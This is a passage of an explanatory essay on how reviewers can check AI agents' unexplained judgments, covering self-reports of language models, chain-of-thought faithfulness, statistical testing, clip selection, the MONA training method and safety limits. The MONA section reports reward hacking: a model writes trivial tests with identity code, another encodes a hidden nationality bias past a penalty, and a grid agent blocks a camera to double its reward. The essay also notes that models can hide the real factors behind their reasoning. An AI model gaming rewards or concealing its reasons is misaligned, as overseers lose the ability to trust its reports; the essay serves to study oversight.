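With so few people and puzzles, luck could account for some of this. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of 10 changes would be rises about once in 18 tries. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes with this mix of rises and falls can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 times its standard error, which is still encouraging but much less decisive.

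The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other strong moves by AlphaZero. The new puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The student networks did have a comparison group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on a concept beat this group on that concept, but they also beat it on random positions. Some of what they learned was therefore useful beyond the concept, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

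The study is good preliminary evidence that people can learn something useful from a network. However, the method produces only example positions, so Schut and colleagues had to put the lesson into words themselves. They could explain single moves fairly well. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but lost if it isn't.

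We can check that explanation by moving one pawn. A second puzzle illustrates the same concept with a different plan, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The teaching results also don't establish that the shared direction caused AlphaZero's moves, because a pattern that only accompanies good moves could be just as teachable.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

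A language model can easily produce a fluent reason whenever someone asks for one, but it is hard to find out whether the reason is true. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' reasons were true by giving the models preferences that no one could guess.

Researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between apartments. Every option has five attributes, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −30 for quiet, and two apartments differ only in these. The first scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 72 − 6 = 66 for the first and 40 − 27 = 13 for the second, so Macbeth takes the first.

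Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 such choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best fitted those choices. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see any of their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

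The correlations between the reported weights and the fitted ones were:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' guesses were almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense can't explain the later results. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The models practised on half of the characters and were tested on the other half, so they weren't repeating memorised answers. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found when people describe their own weights is about 0.80.

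These reports are partly true accounts of the cause, because they indicate which changes to an apartment would change the choice. A reward decomposition gives a reviewer similar information, but the agent has to learn the parts separately. The fitted weights, however, summarise behaviour, and a network can act as if it multiplied light by 80 without doing that calculation internally. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have given the models a separate tendency to describe themselves correctly, in which case later training could change the choices without changing the description.

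Practice also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense probably shapes both the choice of cereal and any guess about the reasons for it. Some of the gain might also come from learning how to use the scale.

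### Written reasoning

Plunkett and colleagues asked the models directly about weights, but a reviewer is more likely to read a reasoning model's chain of thought. Even when the written steps are part of the computation, they can leave out whatever decided the answer. Plunkett and colleagues cite a paper with this finding, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

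The two results are compatible. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can report a factor when asked about it, while studies of written reasoning usually test whether it mentions the factor unprompted. A model might pass the first test and fail the second. A chain of thought that sounds right may still misdescribe how the model made its choice, unless someone has checked it against the model's behaviour.

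Training a model to write better-looking reasoning could make this worse, since the model might learn to hide the real factors behind its choices. Plunkett and colleagues suggest training it to report known weights accurately instead, but they haven't tested whether this makes its chains of thought more faithful. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that reading a model's written reasoning had become a less dependable way to monitor it.

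### What a language model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a summary called *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It compares these parts to the thoughts a person can describe, as opposed to the unnoticed processing that controls posture and breathing.

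The method starts from a small change to the activations at one layer. The change affects the final layer at the current word and at later ones, and calculus gives the size of each effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally likely to produce, rather than what it happens to produce in one context.

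In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was near the top of the list. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby".

They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part that this method could express in words and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for about 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. So most of a model's representation of a concept has little direct effect on its answers about that concept.

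A model can also hold a result it never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through, the list of words included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither number appeared in the text.

Another experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's stated reasons. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the top words. When asked which part of speech came next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" did appear. The grammar guided the model both times, so a factor can drive an answer without being in a form the model is ready to report, and the model can work out a correct reason only once someone asks for it.

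These swaps are strong evidence about what causes a model's reports, but weaker evidence about what causes its decisions, because choosing a sport and reporting it are nearly the same act. To test the link to behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to produce ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Removing the related concepts from its activations undid most of the improvement, which suggests that some of the concepts a model is ready to put into words also guide its behaviour.

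The method misses ideas that the model's vocabulary has no single word for, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also needs a network that outputs words. Leela outputs moves and evaluations, so the same calculation would show which moves an activation makes more likely, but someone would still have to explain why.

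## What can a reviewer check when there is no plan to read?

Someone may have to approve an agent's choice even when an explanation of the network's judgment is missing or wrong. The agent's output determines what that person can check. Suppose two reviewers each supervise an agent at the junction. The first agent, a planner, reports that north leads to B, that the box there gives a reward of 10 seven times in ten, and that north is therefore worth 6.3. The second reports only its scores, 6.3 for north and 5.4 for south.

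### A plan and two scores

Both reviewers hear that someone emptied the box at B this morning. The first finds the outdated step in the plan, changes the payoff to 0 and sees that the agent should go south. The second has a score that nothing connects to the news, so they have no reason to object unless they already know that north leads to B.

The first reviewer can also test one step by itself, for example by opening the box at B a few dozen times without walking there from the junction.

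A reviewer can catch some mistakes from the scores alone. The largest prize is 10 and lies one step away, so a score above 9 at the junction must be wrong. A reviewer can also compare successive scores. If the best score at B is 7, the score for north should be 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. This comparison catches some values that are only partly learned, but it misses the empty box because the old scores of 7 and 6.3 are still consistent. Many futures can have the same value, so the second reviewer can't work backwards from 6.3 to the step that went wrong.

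A plan can be wrong too, and if the process is irreducible, the plan's errors are hard to find. For example, a planner might forecast a million steps of Rule 110. If it approximated some steps to save work, the reviewer has no general way to test those steps except by running them. If it ran every step, the reviewer can check any row against the one before it, using the rule's eight entries. But if only one row contains a mistake, checking 1,000 rows at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one wrong cell can change much of the later rows.

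The reviewer also usually sees only the line the planner chose. In the chess game with the fortress, every line Stockfish examined looked good for its side, so a person who read its plan might not have found a move to dispute.

### Comparing scores with results

A reviewer without a plan can let the agent act many times and compare its scores with the returns it gets. Suppose we scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be the true average return and m the average over n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

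P( |m − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The inequality holds whatever the returns look like between 0 and 1, because no single run can move the average by more than 1/n. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs. These figures cover the worst case, and fewer runs are often enough. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and 1 occurs 70% of the time, the usual approximation gives about 323 runs for an error of 0.05.

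At the junction, returns lie between 0 and 9, so an error of 0.05 on the scaled returns is 0.45 in the original units. The scores for north and south differ by 0.9, so 738 runs in each direction would barely be enough to tell them apart.

An overall average can hide errors that cancel out, so the reviewer should group the runs by score. Runs that the agent scored near 0.7, for example, should have an average return near 0.7. If there are ten groups and each is allowed a 0.5% chance of a misleading average, the chance that any of them is misleading is at most 5%. The formula then requires 1,199 runs per group, or about 12,000 in all.

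An agent may pass and still have uninformative scores. The circuit agent that gave every case 0.25 would pass because its score matched the average, although it was wrong in every case. The runs also test only the actions the agent takes. If going south is really worth 8, trips north won't reveal it, so someone has to send the agent south to find out.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the agent has stopped learning, and that the test situations occur as often as they will in real use. If someone removes the prize after the test, the result no longer applies. The consequences must also appear soon enough for the reviewer to observe them, so testing a decision 738 times is impractical if its effects take ten years to appear.

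### Looking for rare harm

An average return can look fine even if one run in 500 ends in disaster, so a reviewer may want to count disasters separately. If each run causes harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 harmless runs, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 1 in 1,000. After n harmless runs, the limit is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

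A limit of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that makes a million decisions would cause harm about 1,000 times. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the reviewer needs about three million harmless runs.

The mix of test conditions matters even more here than it does for averages. Suppose a ship-steering agent is dangerous only in storms, and 30 of the 3,000 test runs were in storms. Those 30 runs are consistent with a harm rate of nearly 1 in 10 in storms. If the owner then moves the ship to a stormier coast, the limit of 1 in 1,000 no longer holds. An opponent can also change the conditions. KataGo's record in ordinary games did not show how often it would lose to a player who deliberately built rings of stones.

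The count is also reliable only if the testers recognise harm when it happens, which can be difficult if the agent has learned harmful behaviour that looks acceptable.

### Watching selected episodes

A simulator can produce thousands of episodes, more than a person can watch, so a program may have to choose which ones the reviewer sees. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) used records that an agent can easily keep, such as its learned values and how often it visited each state. From these, they selected short clips of the agent's best and worst moments, common and rare situations, and situations where it was certain or uncertain which action to choose.

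The researchers tested the clips with three agents that played Frogger, a video game where a frog must cross a road and a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from further away but scored lower. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never got across the river. Participants watched clips of about five seconds, usually four per agent, and marked where they thought each agent spent its time. The researchers compared these answers with 2,000 test episodes. The table shows the error in the answers, from 0 (matching the truth) to 1 (as far from it as possible).

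| Clips shown | Good player | Far-sighted agent | Agent that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Worst moments | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Common situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Clips of the best moments gave a fairly accurate picture of the good player but a very misleading one of the agent that avoids water. Clips of the worst moments were fairly accurate for the agent that avoids water and very misleading for the good player. A reviewer who doesn't yet know which sort of agent they have can't tell which clips to trust. The mixed selection avoided large errors, though it was never the most accurate in this table and had six clips instead of four. The results come from 77 people and one game, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that the more accurate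 set of clips depended on the agent.

Selected clips show how an agent behaves, but they can't be used to estimate how often it behaves that way, because they aren't a random sample. Clips chosen by the agent's learned values can also miss situations that those values misjudge. For example, if a Go program scores a doomed ring of stones as safe, a search for the positions it scores lowest will probably miss that one.

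All of this assumes that the simulator includes whatever will matter in reality. That is harder if the process is irreducible, because a simplified model's results may diverge from the real outcome.

### Approving one step at a time

Reviewers run all of these tests after training, and comparing scores with returns doesn't check whether the reward is a good measure of what people want. If it is a poor one, an agent can collect a lot of reward by doing something people would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. This is especially hard to spot when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

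Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, move the review into training. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later. A MONA agent learns to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. Rewards from later steps are not credited to earlier ones, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick now that will earn reward later. It still learns to take useful first steps, as long as the overseer can recognize them as useful.

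In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

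Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Each right answer earned a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

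With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, but its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. Any reviewer can use this kind of test, because it requires neither a plan nor access to the network, but the reviewer has to guess which detail to change.

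The penalty had little effect. The researchers once reversed its sign by accident, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. The MONA model was protected because the reward for the final decision was never used to train the summary step.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the first two rows below from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and added a version in which a simple trained model gives the approval:

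| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath also ran most settings only once.

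Language models graded the tests and summaries in these experiments, and in the grid the ideal approval came from the calculated values of the intended policy. Because no person approved anything, the results are stronger evidence for the training method than for human foresight.

The approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary, nationality influenced the decisions again. MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

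### What approval costs

A MONA agent won't learn a good action if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer who scored the move at the time would have discouraged it.

An overseer who thinks the box at B pays out half the time will value going north from the junction at 4.5 and going south at 5.4. An agent trained on that overseer's approval goes south, even if it has opened the box hundreds of times and won 70% of the time. It loses 0.9 per trip on average because the overseer's estimate never changes. An ordinary Q-learning agent would have corrected the error from experience.

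Training an agent on an overseer's approval doesn't limit it to what the overseer could do alone, because it's often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the true value of taking it and then following the expert's policy. They still advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, since they thought people could probably detect and correct those systems' reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

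If there is no shortcut for predicting a step's consequences, the overseer faces the same limit as the agent. They can approve the step because it resembles steps that worked before, but then they are also relying on a learned value.

### When an unexplained judgment deserves trust

People have long relied on experts who can't explain their judgments. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent years documenting errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but found that they mostly agreed (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

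They describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers worked through particular cases with them and identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

According to Kahneman and Klein, intuition of this kind needs an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and a person who has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses and fire commanders usually meet both conditions. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and in a large study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate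 feedback only if the task is predictable.

An expert's confidence isn't a substitute for either condition. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he stayed sure after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

### Applying the two conditions to learned values

Kahneman and Klein wrote mainly about people, but their first condition applies to any learner, since nobody can learn a cue that doesn't exist. Chess meets the condition because its rules never change and some features of a position reliably favour one side. Predicting a distant cell of Rule 110 seems to fail it for an agent that has to answer in one pass, so a deterministic environment can still be too irregular for trustworthy intuition. Predicting a summary of the system, such as one found by coarse-graining, might meet the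 condition.

The second condition is harder to judge. Q-learning gives an agent feedback after every step, but because it bootstraps, much of that feedback is a guess. On the long combination locks, the guesses were often badly wrong. A reviewer should therefore ask how long real results took to arrive in training, as well as how many updates there were.

Feedback can also be misleading even when it is prompt. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A learning agent also affects the evidence it learns from, as when the junction agent stops exploring after one empty box or KataGo trains against copies of itself.

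Experts are often good at one part of their job and bad at another. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable but less so on signs of fraud. A reviewer should therefore apply the conditions to the kind of decision at hand, not to the agent as a whole. Visit counts like those Sequeira and Gervasio used can help the reviewer judge how much experience supports a score. An action's score has had a chance to become accurate if the agent has taken that action 5,000 times in a given state, but it is close to a guess if the agent has taken it only twice. Large networks rarely receive exactly the same state again, so someone has to decide which past situations count as similar, and a bad choice can make a new situation look familiar.

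The reviewer's own intuition has to meet the same conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgment with statistical or mechanical methods, mostly in psychology and medicine. The methods were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. Many of these tasks had only weak cues. The methods used those cues more consistently than people did but were still often wrong. So in an irregular environment, a reviewer's disagreement with a score isn't by itself a good reason to overrule it. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise such methods, because conditions change, but they warn that supervisors tend to become less vigilant once a machine is in charge.

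### Instructions that need no forecast

Even if neither the agent nor the reviewer can foresee the details, the reviewer can still limit which kinds of outcome are acceptable. Suppose an agent controls how much river water enters a tank that overflows at 5 metres. Nobody can predict the next day's flow, but the engineers know that the water never rises faster than 0.1 metres per minute and that the valve takes 10 minutes to close. The water can rise by at most 1 metre in that time, so a rule that starts closing the valve at 4 metres prevents an overflow. The engineers need only a limit on the worst case, which can be much easier to find than a forecast. The drawback is that the valve will sometimes close when there was no danger.

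A rule like this works only if there is still time to act when it takes effect. In Sokoban, a careless push can't always be undone, so a rule triggered by visible trouble may take effect too late, and it's better to restrict irreversible actions. Farquhar and colleagues give the examples of an agent that works on a computer but may not fully delete files, and one that manages a data centre freely within a safe range. They add that such limits are hard to set in less controlled environments, because there are usually many ways to reach the same result. For example, an agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it with blanks. It's better to require that the contents stay recoverable, and a backup that the agent can't reach is a practical way to enforce this.

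A reviewer can also tell the agent when to stop and ask, for example when a situation was rare in its training or when an action would commit more than a fixed sum of money. The reviewer can choose that sum by deciding how large a loss is acceptable, without estimating how likely the loss is.

Any such limit depends on a measurement that the agent can't change, unlike the camera in Camera Dropbox.
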